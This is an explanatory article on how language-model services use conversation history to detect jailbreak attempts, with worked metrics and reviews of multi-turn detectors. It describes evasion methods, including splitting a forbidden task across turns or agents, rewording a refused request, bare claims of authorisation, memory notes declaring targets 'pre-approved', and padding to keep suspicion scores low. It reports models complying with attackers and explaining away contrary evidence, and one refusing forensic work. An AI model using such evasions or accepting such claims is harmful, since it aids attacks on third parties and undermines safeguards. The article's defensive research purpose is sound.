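# How deployed language model services use conversational context to detect and refuse jailbreak attempts

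## How a language model service answers a request, and what a jailbreak attempt is

A large language model is a program that continues a piece of text. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, called providers, run these models on their servers. People use the models through the providers' chat apps or through products that other businesses, called operators, build on them. Providers forbid some uses, such as getting help with malware or chemical weapons, but some people try anyway. A jailbreak attempt is a message or series of messages meant to get a model to give help that its safeguards should block.

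Providers run automatic checks for jailbreak attempts. A check that reads each message separately can miss a forbidden request spread over several innocent-looking messages. Newer checks therefore read more of the conversation, and some read the reply while the model is still writing it. How much a check can read depends on how text moves through the service.

### The path of a request

Suppose a visitor to a cooking website asks its chat assistant how long to boil an egg, gets an answer, and then types "and a duck egg?" The second message means little on its own. The assistant can answer it only because the website's software sends the earlier question and answer along with it.

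Each request to the model starts with the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions, such as to discuss only recipes, and which users normally don't see. The earlier turns come next. Each turn is one message from the user or the model, labeled with who wrote it. The new message goes last. When a user asks a tenth question, the software sends the previous nine again, with their answers.

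An application normally has to resend the earlier conversation with each new message, because the model keeps nothing between requests. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes each request as "independent and stateless". The University of Cambridge's *Keeping track of information*, a notebook for people learning to program with these models, warns that "YOU must manage any information that needs to be carried over time". Providers also offer to store the history so that the developer sends only the new message. The provider then supplies the earlier text to the model, and OpenAI still bills all of it as input on every turn.

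A check, like the model, receives only what the service passes to it, which may differ from the actual conversation. One reason is that a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, so a long conversation may not fit. Google tells developers in *Manage application history* to select the relevant history for each call. If the operator's software drops the first twenty turns to save space, the check cannot take them into account unless the service has kept a copy elsewhere.

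Developers can also invent parts of the conversation history. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* says that earlier assistant messages "don't have to come from Claude", the company's model, and that developers can write them themselves. They may have a good reason, such as showing the model an example of the format it should follow, but a check may then be reading a reply that the model never gave. Anthropic's older models also accept a prefill, where the developer writes the opening words of the reply and the model continues from there. Models after the Claude 4.5 generation reject prefills with an error. All of these methods require direct access to the model, which a visitor typing into the cooking site's chat box doesn't have.

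Once the request arrives, the model produces its reply in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It calculates how likely each possible token is to come next, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats with the longer text. A reply of a few hundred words takes several hundred rounds. Most chat services stream the reply, sending each piece to the user as soon as it is generated. A check that runs only on the finished reply is too late to keep a streamed reply from the user, so providers also run checks before and during generation.

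### Two places where a refusal can start

Either the model itself or a separate program called a classifier can stop a request. Providers train their models to turn down certain requests, which a model does in ordinary text by writing that it can't help. A classifier scores how likely a text is to belong to a forbidden class, and the service can block a request or cut off a reply when the score is too high. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the classifiers around Claude Fable 5, a model the company released in June 2026, as smaller AI systems that check for harmful requests and output during an interaction. Some of the company's classifiers are themselves Claude models that Anthropic has prompted or specially trained for this.

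A classifier block and a refusal that the model writes itself can look much the same to a user, but the operator's software can distinguish them, at least at Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a classifier block ends the reply with a machine-readable "refusal" marker, while the model's own refusal arrives as normal text without one. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) wrote in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that both kinds carry the marker, but according to the current documentation, only classifier blocks do. An operator who counts only the markers will therefore undercount refusals.

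The clearest evidence for using classifiers as well as the model's own refusals is a test in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Anthropic generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts, including many of the most effective attacks then known, and sent them to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model alone blocked 14% of them, while the model with classifiers blocked more than 95%. The 14% is a poor guide to everyday misuse, since Anthropic chose the prompts for their strength and the model dates from 2024, but the gap is still very large. The classifiers added 23.7% to the computing cost, which was a real argument against them at the time, but Anthropic puts the extra cost of the successor system at about 1%.

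Classifiers are also quicker to fix than the main model. Anthropic trains them on examples that it generates from a written list of allowed and disallowed content. When a new attack appears, it can revise the list and train a new classifier without changing the main model. An attacker also has to get past both the model and the classifier, which have different weaknesses. For example, a role-play that draws the model into character may not change the score of a classifier that checks only for chemistry.

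Training the model itself to refuse harmful requests remains useful alongside classifiers because it can cover misuse that the classifiers weren't trained to catch. For example, Anthropic did not design Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers to deal with ordinary fraud, cheating in games or theft from crypto wallets, though other classifiers handle some of that. The model can also refuse one part of a request and answer the rest, whereas a classifier's block stops the reply. Anthropic calls the combination of training and classifiers "defense in depth" and also analyzes patterns of misuse later, reasoning that no single layer is perfect.

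### What counts as a jailbreak attempt

People in the field normally use "jailbreak" more narrowly than the definition above, which, read literally, would cover someone who just asks for a nerve agent recipe. Anthropic describes jailbreaks as "unusual ways of prompting an AI model to bypass its safeguards", so a jailbreak attempt must both seek forbidden help and use some technique to get around the refusal. A plainly harmful request uses no such technique and is usually easier to catch, because the harm is explicit in its wording.

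In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2026) sorted jailbreak techniques into seven families, including impersonation, persuasion and obfuscation, after a red-teaming challenge (an organised effort to find a system's weaknesses by attacking it). They also collected 1,364 multi-turn Italian dialogues in which the hostile purpose emerges gradually, and they observe that existing defences mostly deal with single-turn attacks. Some checks look for forbidden content instead of particular techniques. Anthropic's 2025 classifiers learned to distinguish allowed content from forbidden content, although Anthropic rewrote some of the training examples in the style of known jailbreaks. Such a check can still stop a new technique if the forbidden content is visible in the request or the reply.

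Prompt injection is a different problem from jailbreaking, although the two often appear together. In a jailbreak, the user is the adversary, whereas in what Anthropic's *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections* calls indirect prompt injection, the user is trusted and an attacker has planted instructions in something the model reads for that user, such as a web page, an email or an uploaded file. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise the day's email when one of the emails contains an instruction to send the user's passwords to a stranger. The check for injection also has to look for something different. Anthropic suggests asking a small model whether the material contains instructions meant to redirect the assistant, which need not mention any forbidden subject.

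Organizations use these terms differently. Anthropic groups jailbreaks with "direct" prompt injection, in which the user types the hostile instructions. According to the OECD's summary, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST lists direct and indirect prompt injection alongside "misuse violations".

Some requests on sensitive subjects are harmless. In Anthropic's example, recipes for mustard are fine but recipes for mustard gas are not. Security work is harder to tell apart from an attack. Anthropic counts taking malware apart to see how it works, analysing logs after a break-in and asking about historical vulnerabilities as benign. These requests share most of their vocabulary with an attack, so a check that relies on vocabulary will refuse them by mistake.

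### Two hard cases

Suppose a novelist writing a murder mystery asks which poisons a country doctor in 1890 might have mistaken for a stomach illness. The subject is sensitive, but the request is harmless, and the answer is in any decent history of crime. A few turns later the novelist asks for a preparation that would work today, with quantities, "so that the scene feels real". By the definition, this is a jailbreak attempt only if the novel is a pretext, because a sincere novelist isn't trying to get around anything. But the two conversations can be identical word for word, and the instructions would work equally well in either case, so a provider that wants to withhold working instructions has to refuse the sincere novelist too. Although the definition depends on the person's intent, a classifier has only the text, so in practice it classifies the request by the help being asked for.

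The security engineer is worse off. She wants to break into her own server to find its weak points, which is a normal part of her job. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four classes: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. Hers is high-risk dual use, where the company writes that the difference between legitimate and harmful work is "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". The text of a request can't reliably establish either fact, since an attacker can also type "this is my server". So for Fable 5 Anthropic said it expected to block this kind of work until it had better ways to limit access to people it knows to be legitimate. Her plain request is not a jailbreak attempt, but it becomes one if she is refused and rewords it until something gets through, even though her purpose hasn't changed.

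A similar case arose in June 2026, when Amazon researchers reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The US government responded by placing export controls on the model, which led Anthropic to withdraw it for everyone. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, founder Katie Moussouris, who had read the researchers' paper, described the method. The researchers asked the model to review code for security problems, and it refused. They then asked it to fix the code, which it did, and with several manual steps they turned the results into scripts that test the repairs. Moussouris argued that this "is not a guardrail bypass" but only the find, fix and test routine that defenders go through every day.

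Anthropic agreed that the work was routine and defensive, and found that weaker models could do it too, but still classed the method as a minor jailbreak. The company sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably benign so that they are less likely to miss a harmful one. It calls this a "safety margin", and the method worked on requests within it. Moussouris seems right about the work, but the rewording did get the model past a deliberate block. Whether the safeguards *should* have withheld that help is a question about the provider's policy that can't be settled by defining a jailbreak. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that stops the method more than 99% of the time, and accepted that it would flag more harmless coding and debugging.

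### How to measure a classifier

A classifier's score might run from 0 to 1. The provider picks a threshold and flags any conversation that scores above it. A flag may lead to a refusal, a further check or a review. To see how well this works, someone has to label a set of conversations as attacks or harmless and compare the labels with the flags. The 1,000 conversations in this table are invented.

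| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak attempts | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Harmless conversations | 38 | 912 | 950 |
| Total | 78 | 922 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of real attacks that the classifier flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that it flags, 38 of 950, or 4%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, 40 of 78, or about 51%. Nearly half the flags are wrong despite the low false positive rate because harmless conversations far outnumber attacks. Precision drops further as attacks become rarer, even if the classifier stays the same.

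Published results often give only some of these numbers. The 95% in Anthropic's 2025 test is the recall of the model and its classifiers together. The company also reported that the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 real conversations, a rough stand-in for the false positive rate. Calculating precision from those two figures would also require knowing how common attacks are in the traffic. All the measures also depend on how requests are labelled. A flag on the Amazon researchers' request to fix the code would count as a success if the labeller followed Anthropic's blocking policy, but as a false positive if Moussouris did the labelling.

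Plain accuracy, the share of all conversations that the classifier gets right, is not much use here. It is 95.2% in the table, and a classifier that never flagged anything would score 95%. Researchers often report F1 instead, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 for the table is 62.5%. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a classifier cannot get a good F1 by flagging everything. If recall is 100% and precision is 1%, their ordinary average is about 50%, but F1 is about 2%.

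F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, but a provider may not want to. Suppose the provider raises the threshold and the classifier flags 30 of the attacks and 8 of the harmless conversations. Recall falls to 60%, precision rises to 79%, and F1 improves to 68%, although ten more attacks get through. A provider worried about weapons recipes might well prefer the lower threshold despite its worse F1, and the cooking website would probably choose the higher one.

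## What counts as context, and when it changes the verdict

A classifier's performance on those measures depends partly on how much information it receives. A check that receives only the latest message can score a request very differently from one that receives the whole conversation. Context means anything a check receives besides the latest message, including information from outside the conversation. The table starts with the latest message and adds one layer of context at a time.

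| Layer | What it can reveal that the narrower layers can't |
|---|---|
| Latest message | A forbidden request that the user states openly |
| Earlier user turns | What "it" or "that one" refers to, and where a series of questions is heading |
| The model's earlier replies | How much help the user already has |
| Other material the model reads (files, search results, memory, tool output) | Requests and content that the user never typed |
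| Account history | One task split over separate conversations, or a run of refusals last week |
| Patterns over many accounts | The same attack arriving from dozens of accounts, or one task shared among them |

*SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks that unfold over several turns, uses three broader levels: a single turn, a session (one conversation) and several linked sessions. It argues that a provider can detect an attack only at a level where its purpose is visible. If someone splits a task over four conversations, a check can read each one in full and find nothing wrong.

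The model's earlier replies are worth checking, even though the provider's own system wrote them, because in some attacks the user's messages stay bland and the model supplies the harmful content. In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta and Masoudi (2026) tested a detector that reads only the user's messages. They compared 149 successful attacks, in which an automated attacker began with innocuous questions and gradually narrowed the subject, with 2,000 conversations from real chat logs. Given one attack and one ordinary conversation, the detector should score the attack higher. It did so about 50% of the time when it scored each message separately, which is no better than chance. When it read three messages at once, it did so only about 30% of the time, meaning it tended to rate the attackers' messages as safer than ordinary people's. Some of the ordinary conversations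 contained jailbreak templates, which will have made the detector look somewhat worse than it is.

Files and search results matter because they can contain a request that doesn't appear in the user's message. For example, a user could put a forbidden request in a document and type only "please do what the attached file asks". Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* says the checks on its Fable models cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results, memory and material from connected services.

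Account history can show that an innocent question came from an account that had five related requests refused the day before. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the person typing may not be the account's owner. *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (Axios, 2026) reports that some attackers appeared to be using compromised company accounts, whose history would presumably come mostly from ordinary employees. Comparing many accounts might still reveal something odd, such as forty of them sending the same unusual prompt within an hour.

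### Why single messages are not enough

Services have reason to read context if an attacker can pursue a forbidden aim over several turns that are each harmless on their own. A filter that checks each turn separately would then have to either miss some attacks or refuse many harmless messages.

If 1,000 people send the message "what temperature does that need?" in harmless conversations and five send it during attacks, a check that reads only that message gives all 1,005 copies the same score, so any threshold flags all of them or none. A better classifier would have the same problem, because the difference is in the rest of the conversation, which it never receives.

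There is decent evidence for the premises. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026), which proposes a new defence, cites earlier work in which human attackers using several turns succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences that single-turn attacks beat less than 10% of the time. The attackers' skill may explain some of that gap. In *THRD* (2026), Ma, Xu and colleagues looked at when their own detection system first refused something during multi-turn attacks, and in over 70% of cases it was at the second turn or later.

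Ma and colleagues also tested the conclusion by applying two defences designed for single messages to each turn separately. They used a small open model, Llama 3 8B, and an automated attack in which several AI models plan together. Without a defence, 87% of attacks on one standard set of harmful tasks succeeded. PROACT cut that to 47% and hardly changed how often the model refused harmless prompts that look risky. SAGE cut it to 17.5%, but the model then refused 99.6% of those harmless prompts. These results are close to the predicted choice between letting attacks through and refusing harmless requests.

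In the same experiment, both defences let through less than 7% of attempts using a different multi-turn attack, even without reading any history. This is apparently because that attack leaves more visible traces in individual messages. Single-turn checks have to miss some multi-turn attacks, but how many depends on how carefully the attacker makes each message look harmless.

Reading the whole conversation doesn't entirely remove the problem either. Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *One Turn Too Late* that an honest user and an attacker can send the same series of harmless-looking messages. The novelist asking about poisons is one such honest user.

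### Would checking the reply be enough?

A provider that checks the model's replies might not need to consider conversational context. Even if the questions seem innocent, the forbidden help has to appear in a reply eventually, and a check could stop it there.

Shen and colleagues note that the same questions can be safe if the model answers in generalities and harmful if it gives working details. A check that reads only the user's messages has to predict which kind of answer the model will give, so it will sometimes refuse a conversation in which the model would not have revealed anything dangerous.

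A reply can be impossible to interpret without the request that produced it. "Yes, but double the second one and leave it overnight" might be about making bread dough or something dangerous. An output check that receives only this sentence doesn't have enough information to distinguish the two, and an input check that receives only "what temperature does that need?" has the same problem. Exchange classifiers address this by judging the reply together with its request.

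Replies that seem harmless on their own can add up to something harmful. In an example from Shen and colleagues, a user who wants to make an explosive asks about ingredients, then reaction conditions, then purification. Each answer might pass as ordinary chemistry. Shen and colleagues define the right moment to block as the first turn at which the reply would give the user enough information to act. Blocking earlier may cut off a chemistry student, while blocking later lets the user get what they need. To find that turn, a check has to account for what the earlier replies revealed.

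### One sentence in two conversations

Context can justify answering a request as well as refusing it. For example, a user might ask, "How long will it take, and will she feel anything?" If the user has been writing about a fourteen-year-old Labrador with cancer, and the vet is coming on Thursday to put her to sleep, the user should get a kind and direct answer. If the user has been asking which of an aunt's medicines would be dangerous in a cup of tea, the user should get no help. A check applied only to the question would have to treat both cases the same way.

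Ma and colleagues found that their system's mistakes on harmless requests came mainly from single keywords, such as "kill" in "kill the process", a programmer's phrase for stopping a program. The words around the keyword show whether the request is harmful. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) bases a test on this. The test contains safe prompts with alarming vocabulary and, for some types, unsafe counterparts made by removing or changing whatever made the originals safe. A classifier that refuses both versions is probably reacting to the vocabulary.

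### The user writes most of it

The user may not have a Labrador. Users write their own turns, choose which files to upload and steer the model's replies with the story they tell. Developers with direct access to the model can also write its earlier replies.

Lying wouldn't help much in this case. A poisoner who invents a sick dog gets an answer about a vet's injection, which doesn't help them poison the aunt's tea. False context helps an attacker when it leaves the answer unchanged, as with the security engineer's claim to own the server.

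Real attackers rely heavily on claims of authorization. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) describes what Cisco Talos, the threat research group at the networking company Cisco, found in prompt logs from the machines of attackers using AI coding tools, including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Most of the time, the attacker simply claimed to be allowed to do the work, and the model complied. Talos found no sophisticated encoding or trickery.

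One operator was building a system to send bulk email to tens of millions of addresses, with subject lines about "your account". The model objected that the recipients had never signed up and called the plan "phishing-adjacent". When the operator replied that the recipients were former users of the site, the model dropped its objection. Some of the address lists carried the names of other companies, which was evidence against the operator's claim, but the model made up an explanation for them. The context didn't help because the model gave one convenient sentence more weight than everything in the conversation that contradicted it.

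Another attacker described the work as a capture-the-flag contest, in which security enthusiasts break into practice systems, but the targets appeared to be live services, including surveillance-camera platforms. A fraud operator saved a note in the tool's persistent memory saying that all targets were "pre-approved", so the claim applied to every later session without being repeated. The wider layers of context aren't necessarily more trustworthy than the narrow ones, since the user may have written the wider layers too.

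The logs also contain a real case of a task split into harmless-looking pieces. A toolkit called Hephaestus divided its attacks among more than a dozen AI agents, with 15 written procedures for the different stages. No agent had the whole plan, so none received a request that looked like a complete attack. Talos found little or no sign that any model objected.

Some models asked for proof of permission, but not consistently. One told a user that testing a company's systems without permission was illegal, and asked for a link to the company's bug bounty programme (a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws) or a written agreement. In one Brazilian operator's logs, the model refused to attack a live website without written authorisation, but in other conversations it went ahead after a remark such as "my own server".

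These logs come from people who exposed them by mistake, so they are not a fair sample of attackers. More careful attackers may need, or use, better methods. The logs are still good evidence that a bare claim of permission often works. They also show how hard it is to recognize legitimate users. One user, whom Talos judged to be a legitimate researcher, had given the model a detailed file listing which hosts it could test and which were off limits. The model receives that file as text from a user, just like the fraud operator's note. In other cases, even with the logs in hand, Talos couldn't easily tell whether someone was working for a client or inventing one. Biasini told Axios that he had hoped for more protection, but that the models "have to actually support" people who do this kind of work for a living.

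One response is to discount what users claim about themselves. *Cognitive Firewall* includes a "zero-trust context" step, named after the security practice of trusting nothing without verification, and applies it to roles that users claim in the conversation. A provider could also give incriminating context more weight than excusing context. This seems reasonable, at least when the answer would be equally useful to a liar, because users have much to gain by claiming permission. Someone who announces a plan to poison an aunt gains nothing by saying so and is worth taking seriously, unless they are joking. Under this approach, honest security engineers may be wrongly refused unless the provider can check their identity outside the conversation.

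### When context misleads

Incriminating context can also be wrong, often because it is out of date. A check that reads the whole conversation rereads a flagged request with every new message. When a check blocks a request to a Fable model, Anthropic's apps by default pass it to a less capable model, which then stays selected. Anthropic warns on its help page that a user who switches back may trigger the same block if the original request is still in the conversation. A toxicologist who asks one flagged question could still be having trouble an hour later, when she only wants help with the holiday rota.

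Anthropic says that editing the earlier message often helps. Starting a new conversation should also help, since the old request is no longer in the context. But Axios reports that some attackers opened new sessions partway through a task to get around restrictions.

Ma and colleagues chose the strictest policy. Once their system refuses one turn, it refuses every later turn without checking it. They reason that the later turns are probably part of the same attack and that each new check gives the attacker another chance. That makes sense if the first refusal was right. But if a check wrongly flags 1% of harmless turns at random, about 26% of harmless thirty-turn conversations (1 − 0.99³⁰) would end in permanent refusal.

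Anthropic's help page says that content the user didn't type can also trigger a block. This is a particular nuisance for people who investigate attacks, because their evidence is full of attack material. According to Cisco Talos' *the story behind the intelligence*, when someone broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the company's main cloud model refused to analyse the forensic data, which delayed the response.

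Harmless material can cause the opposite mistake. Many products automatically add retrieved documents to a user's request to give the model something to base its answer on. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025), five classifiers judged 6,795 harmful requests, each with and without five passages from Wikipedia. The passages changed the verdict in 10.9% of cases on average, and in 72% of those changes, a classifier passed a harmful request it had caught without them. Most of the effect appeared with a single passage. When the classifiers judged replies instead, adding the passages changed 8.4% of verdicts.

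Even the user's own earlier turns can make an attack harder to detect. Sheta and Masoudi also tested their detector on attacks written by people. On Llama 3.1 8B, it scored the attack higher than an ordinary conversation 81% of the time when it scored each message separately, but only 74% of the time when it scored all the user's messages together. They think the harmless turns dilute the signal from the few that matter. Dilution can't fully explain the result, because on Qwen2.5-7B, scoring the messages together worked slightly better than scoring them separately, though neither method did much better than chance.

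A model's own refusals also vary with the conversation history. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, put 60 questions to nine models, each asking for a critical opinion about some type of institution. Claude Opus 5 answered 29% of the time when the question came first, but 11% of the time when it followed a harmless factual question on the same topic. The factual question lowered the answer rate for all nine models. Another opening, followed by the same final question, raised Opus 5's rate to 66% but cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 25% to 2%. The results may differ for requests for dangerous instructions, but an operator who tests a model only with single questions could misjudge what it will refuse in a real conversation.

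Giving an existing classifier more text is not enough. Shen and colleagues tested Llama Guard, a widely used safety classifier, on conversations where the harm built up gradually. It missed 99.8% of the harmful ones, even with the full history and the proposed reply.

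## Detectors that score a whole conversation

The simplest way to check a whole conversation is to label each turn with its author, join the turns into one text, and run a classifier on it. A provider can use an existing safety classifier or ask a general language model whether the transcript looks like a jailbreak attempt. But the computation required rises quickly as the conversation grows, and the extra text can make the classifier less accurate.

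Scoring a long conversation as one text takes a lot of computation because of attention, the step in which a language model compares each token with the others to work out its meaning in context. A text of N tokens needs about N² comparisons, so doubling the length quadruples the work. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 24 turns of 256 tokens each, or 6,144 tokens. Reading them as one text takes about 37.7 million comparisons in each layer of the model, while reading each turn separately would take 24 × 256², or about 1.6 million. A detector that reads the joined text may also have to repeat much of this work after every new turn.

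*DeepContext* (Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) found that language models can become less accurate at detecting attacks when they read a whole conversation. The test used 210 attacks and 800 harmless conversations, and gave four models either the full conversation or only its last five turns. None of the four did better with the full conversation. Llama Guard 4's F1 fell from 0.51 with five turns to 0.42 with all of them, and GPT-5 nano's fell from 0.65 to 0.58, while the other two models changed little or not at all. The harmless turns probably dilute the evidence of an attack. But a check that reads only the last five turns can miss an attack spread over more than five.

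A long conversation doesn't inevitably dilute the evidence of an attack. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) examined the numbers that models compute internally while they process an attack. Harmful conversations were easiest to identify from those numbers when the model had the full history, and generally harder to identify without the history or with the conversation squeezed into a single message. So a long conversation still contains the evidence, and at least part of the problem is how classifiers use it.

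### Adding up suspicion

A detector can avoid rereading the conversation by scoring each turn once and keeping a running total. Old suspicion should probably fade, so the rule shrinks the previous total before adding the new score:

new total = score of this turn + 0.5 × previous total

The scores in this table are invented, and the threshold is 0.8 for single turns and totals alike.

| | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 |
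|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker, turn score | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Attacker, running total | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.76 | **0.98** |
| Nurse, turn score | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Nurse, running total | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.73 | **0.86** | **0.83** |

None of the attacker's turns reaches 0.8, so a check on single turns never flags the attacker, but the running total passes the threshold at turn five. The nurse, who is preparing a talk on accidental overdoses, never asks a question that scores above 0.5, yet the same rule flags her at turn four, one turn earlier than the attacker. If every turn has the same score, the total approaches twice that score, so the rule will eventually flag anyone who keeps asking questions that score above 0.4.

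A threshold of 0.9 would flag this attacker without flagging this nurse. But it would flag a colleague whose questions all score 0.5, because her total reaches 0.94 at turn four. The attacker could also easily evade it by putting a harmless question between each pair of suspicious ones, so that the total peaks at 0.75. Making earlier scores fade more slowly would catch that tactic but also flag more nurses.

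Ma and colleagues built a more elaborate version of this idea. Their system, THRD, needs no training because it works by giving instructions to an existing language model. It has four modules:

- The turn-level risk assessor rates the latest message from 1 to 5.
- The historical context analyzer reads the conversation in order and calls it safe or unsafe. It looks for role-play set-ups, for instance, and for topics that grow steadily more sensitive.
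- The response evaluator judges whether the model's reply might help someone do harm. It runs after the reply has gone out, and only in some cases, so its verdict can affect only the next turn.
- The decision module combines the three results into one risk score.

The decision module uses this formula:

risk = R + (1 − (R − 1)/4) × H

R is the rating of the latest message. H combines the previous turn's warnings about the history and the reply, and is zero if there were none. The bracket falls from 1 to 0 as R rises from 1 to 5, so the history matters most when the latest message looks mild. For example, if H is 2.4, a message rated 2 gets a risk of 3.8. THRD answers normally when the risk is at most 2, answers cautiously up to 3.5 and refuses above that, so it refuses this message but would have answered it normally if H were zero.

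THRD also adds a penalty when the risk score climbs over three turns. Its published formula counts a flat score as climbing, so the penalty could apply to a nurse who stays on one subject as well as to the attacker.

Against the hardest attack Ma and colleagues tried, THRD cut the success rate on Llama 3 8B from 87% to 1.6%. The rate rose to 26% without the history module, 25% without the message ratings and 17% without the reply module, so all three seem to contribute. THRD raised the refusal rate for harmless prompts that look risky only from 16% to 18.8%. However, that test used single prompts, so it doesn't measure how often THRD would refuse someone like the nurse after several turns.

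THRD is also slow. It took 15 to 22 seconds per turn on one graphics card, mostly because of the history module. Few people would wait that long for each answer in a chat, though the delay might be acceptable for high-risk work.

### Learning what to remember

A fixed fade rate applies equally to every turn. DeepContext, Albrethsen and colleagues' detector, instead learns from examples what to keep and what to discard.

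It begins by converting each user message into an embedding, a list of numbers in which messages with similar meanings get similar values. A recurrent neural network, which is a network that carries information from one step to the next, then updates a state of 2,048 numbers that represents the conversation so far. Each number changes as follows:

new value = (1 − z) × old value + z × candidate value

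The network calculates both the candidate and z, which lies between 0 and 1, from the new message and the old state. The closer z is to 1, the more of the old state the network replaces with the candidate. It could therefore learn to keep z near 0 when the user breaks off to ask about boiling an egg, preserving earlier evidence of a jailbreak attempt that the running total would halve. Finally, a classifier scores the state together with the latest message's embedding, so a blatant request can still trigger a flag on its own.

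The state stays the same size however long the conversation gets, so each turn takes about the same amount of computation. DeepContext took 19 milliseconds per turn, compared with 43 for Llama Guard 4 and 125 for Granite Guardian, IBM's safety classifier.

Albrethsen and colleagues trained the detector on 437,058 conversations, about a fifth of them malicious. On their test set, it caught 83% of the attacks with a precision of 86%, for an F1 of 0.84. The next best detectors, Granite Guardian and Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2, scored 0.67. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield caught 11% of the attacks and scored 0.19.

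That is a large lead, but the test favours DeepContext in some ways. Its developers assembled the test set, and some of the conversations come from the same collections as its training data, though not the same conversations. The attacks also had a median of seven turns and the harmless conversations a median of four, so a detector could do fairly well just by raising its risk score with each turn. DeepContext flagged attacks at turn 4.24 on average, but the test didn't measure what the model had already disclosed by then, so we can't tell whether that was soon enough.

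### Comparing turns with one another

A detector with a running state has to compress everything it needs to remember into one list of numbers. Hu and colleagues built a detector that instead keeps the turns separate and compares them.

A first network reads each turn separately and produces a summary of the turn and an embedding for each token. A second, smaller network applies attention across the summaries, which are labeled by position and speaker, so it can connect a question at turn twelve with a refusal at turn three. It can also use the token embeddings when the wording matters. The detector then combines all this into one score for the conversation.

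After training on 98,626 conversations, the detector caught 92.1% of the attacks in a test set of 14,038 conversations and flagged 2.8% of the harmless ones. Its F1 was 0.9394. The best competitor was Claude Opus 4.7, then Anthropic's flagship Opus model, with a reported F1 of 0.8691. That figure appears to be a mistake, because the reported recall of 78.3% and precision of 90.6% give an F1 of 0.84, which widens the gap from about 0.07 to about 0.10. However, Opus is a general model, whereas the detector had trained on thousands of examples of many of the same kinds of attack.

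Removing parts of the detector is a better test of its design. Hu and colleagues replaced the second network with a plain average of the turn summaries and left the first network as it was. Recall fell from 92% to 76%, and the false positive rate rose from 2.8% to 4.6%. Averaging dilutes the signal from any single turn, so this is good evidence that comparing the turns helps. When they instead removed only the ability to look back at individual tokens, recall hardly changed but the false positive rate rose to 5.1%. They think the detector was then reacting to the shape of a conversation, which an attack can share with an ordinary set of step-by-step questions.

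The experiments don't show that this method is more accurate than joining all the turns, because they include no classifier trained on the complete joined text. The baseline called "concatenation" is a Llama model that received only the last four turns, and it caught 36% of the attacks. The new detector keeps only the latest 24 turns and reads at most 256 tokens from each, so it could miss a request buried in a long pasted document.

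### Finding the turn that completes the harm

A provider can't tell from a score for the whole conversation when to step in. Shen and colleagues built TurnGate to find the turn they think should be blocked, which is the one where the next reply would give the user enough to act. TurnGate is a small language model that reads the earlier turns, the new request and the main model's draft reply, then releases or blocks that reply.

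Training it required conversations with that turn marked. An automated attacker pursued 400 harmful aims in chemistry and cybersecurity by asking one innocent-looking question at a time, until an evaluator judged that the answers together were enough. The turn where this happened got the label "block" and the earlier ones "pass". The same program also pursued 400 harmless aims that used similar technical vocabulary. It generated 20 conversations for each aim, for a total of 8,000 harmful and 8,000 harmless conversations.

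TurnGate first learned to reproduce the labels. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the model by rewarding it for blocking at the marked turn and penalizing it for blocking too early, missing the marked turn or blocking a harmless conversation.

In the test, TurnGate blocked 41% of the harmful conversations at the right turn and another 41% too early. It missed the remaining 18%. It blocked 17% of the harmless conversations, which would be far too many for a public chat service. However, these conversations were deliberately similar to attacks, so the rate should be lower on everyday traffic. The same model, trained on labels for whole conversations, missed only 9% of the harmful ones but blocked 39% of the harmless ones. Labeling the exact turn seems to help mainly by preventing false refusals.

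It is less clear how much TurnGate gains from reading the draft reply. Shen and colleagues also tried GPT-5.2 as a monitor, without special training. It missed 79% of the harmful conversations when it could read the replies and 41% when it read only the user's messages, but the version without replies blocked twice as many harmless conversations. The two versions also followed different instructions, so access to the replies may not explain the whole difference. Still, reading the reply clearly isn't enough for a model to judge well when the user has learned too much.

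TurnGate was much less accurate on subjects it hadn't been trained on. A version trained on chemistry missed 50% of harmful cybersecurity conversations, compared with 21% for a version trained on cybersecurity. The version trained on cybersecurity blocked 26% of harmless chemistry conversations, compared with 3% for one trained on chemistry. A provider would probably need training data for every subject it wants to cover.

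TurnGate also became less effective against persistent attackers. An automated attacker that changed course whenever TurnGate blocked it succeeded 26% of the time after one round of five attempts. After five rounds, it succeeded a little less than 68% of the time, which was still lower than its success rate against the other defences.

### A guarantee and its assumption

All these detectors have test results, but none has a guarantee about how it will perform on the next attack. *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) offers one. It is mainly a method for choosing the threshold, and it works with any detector that gives a score at each turn.

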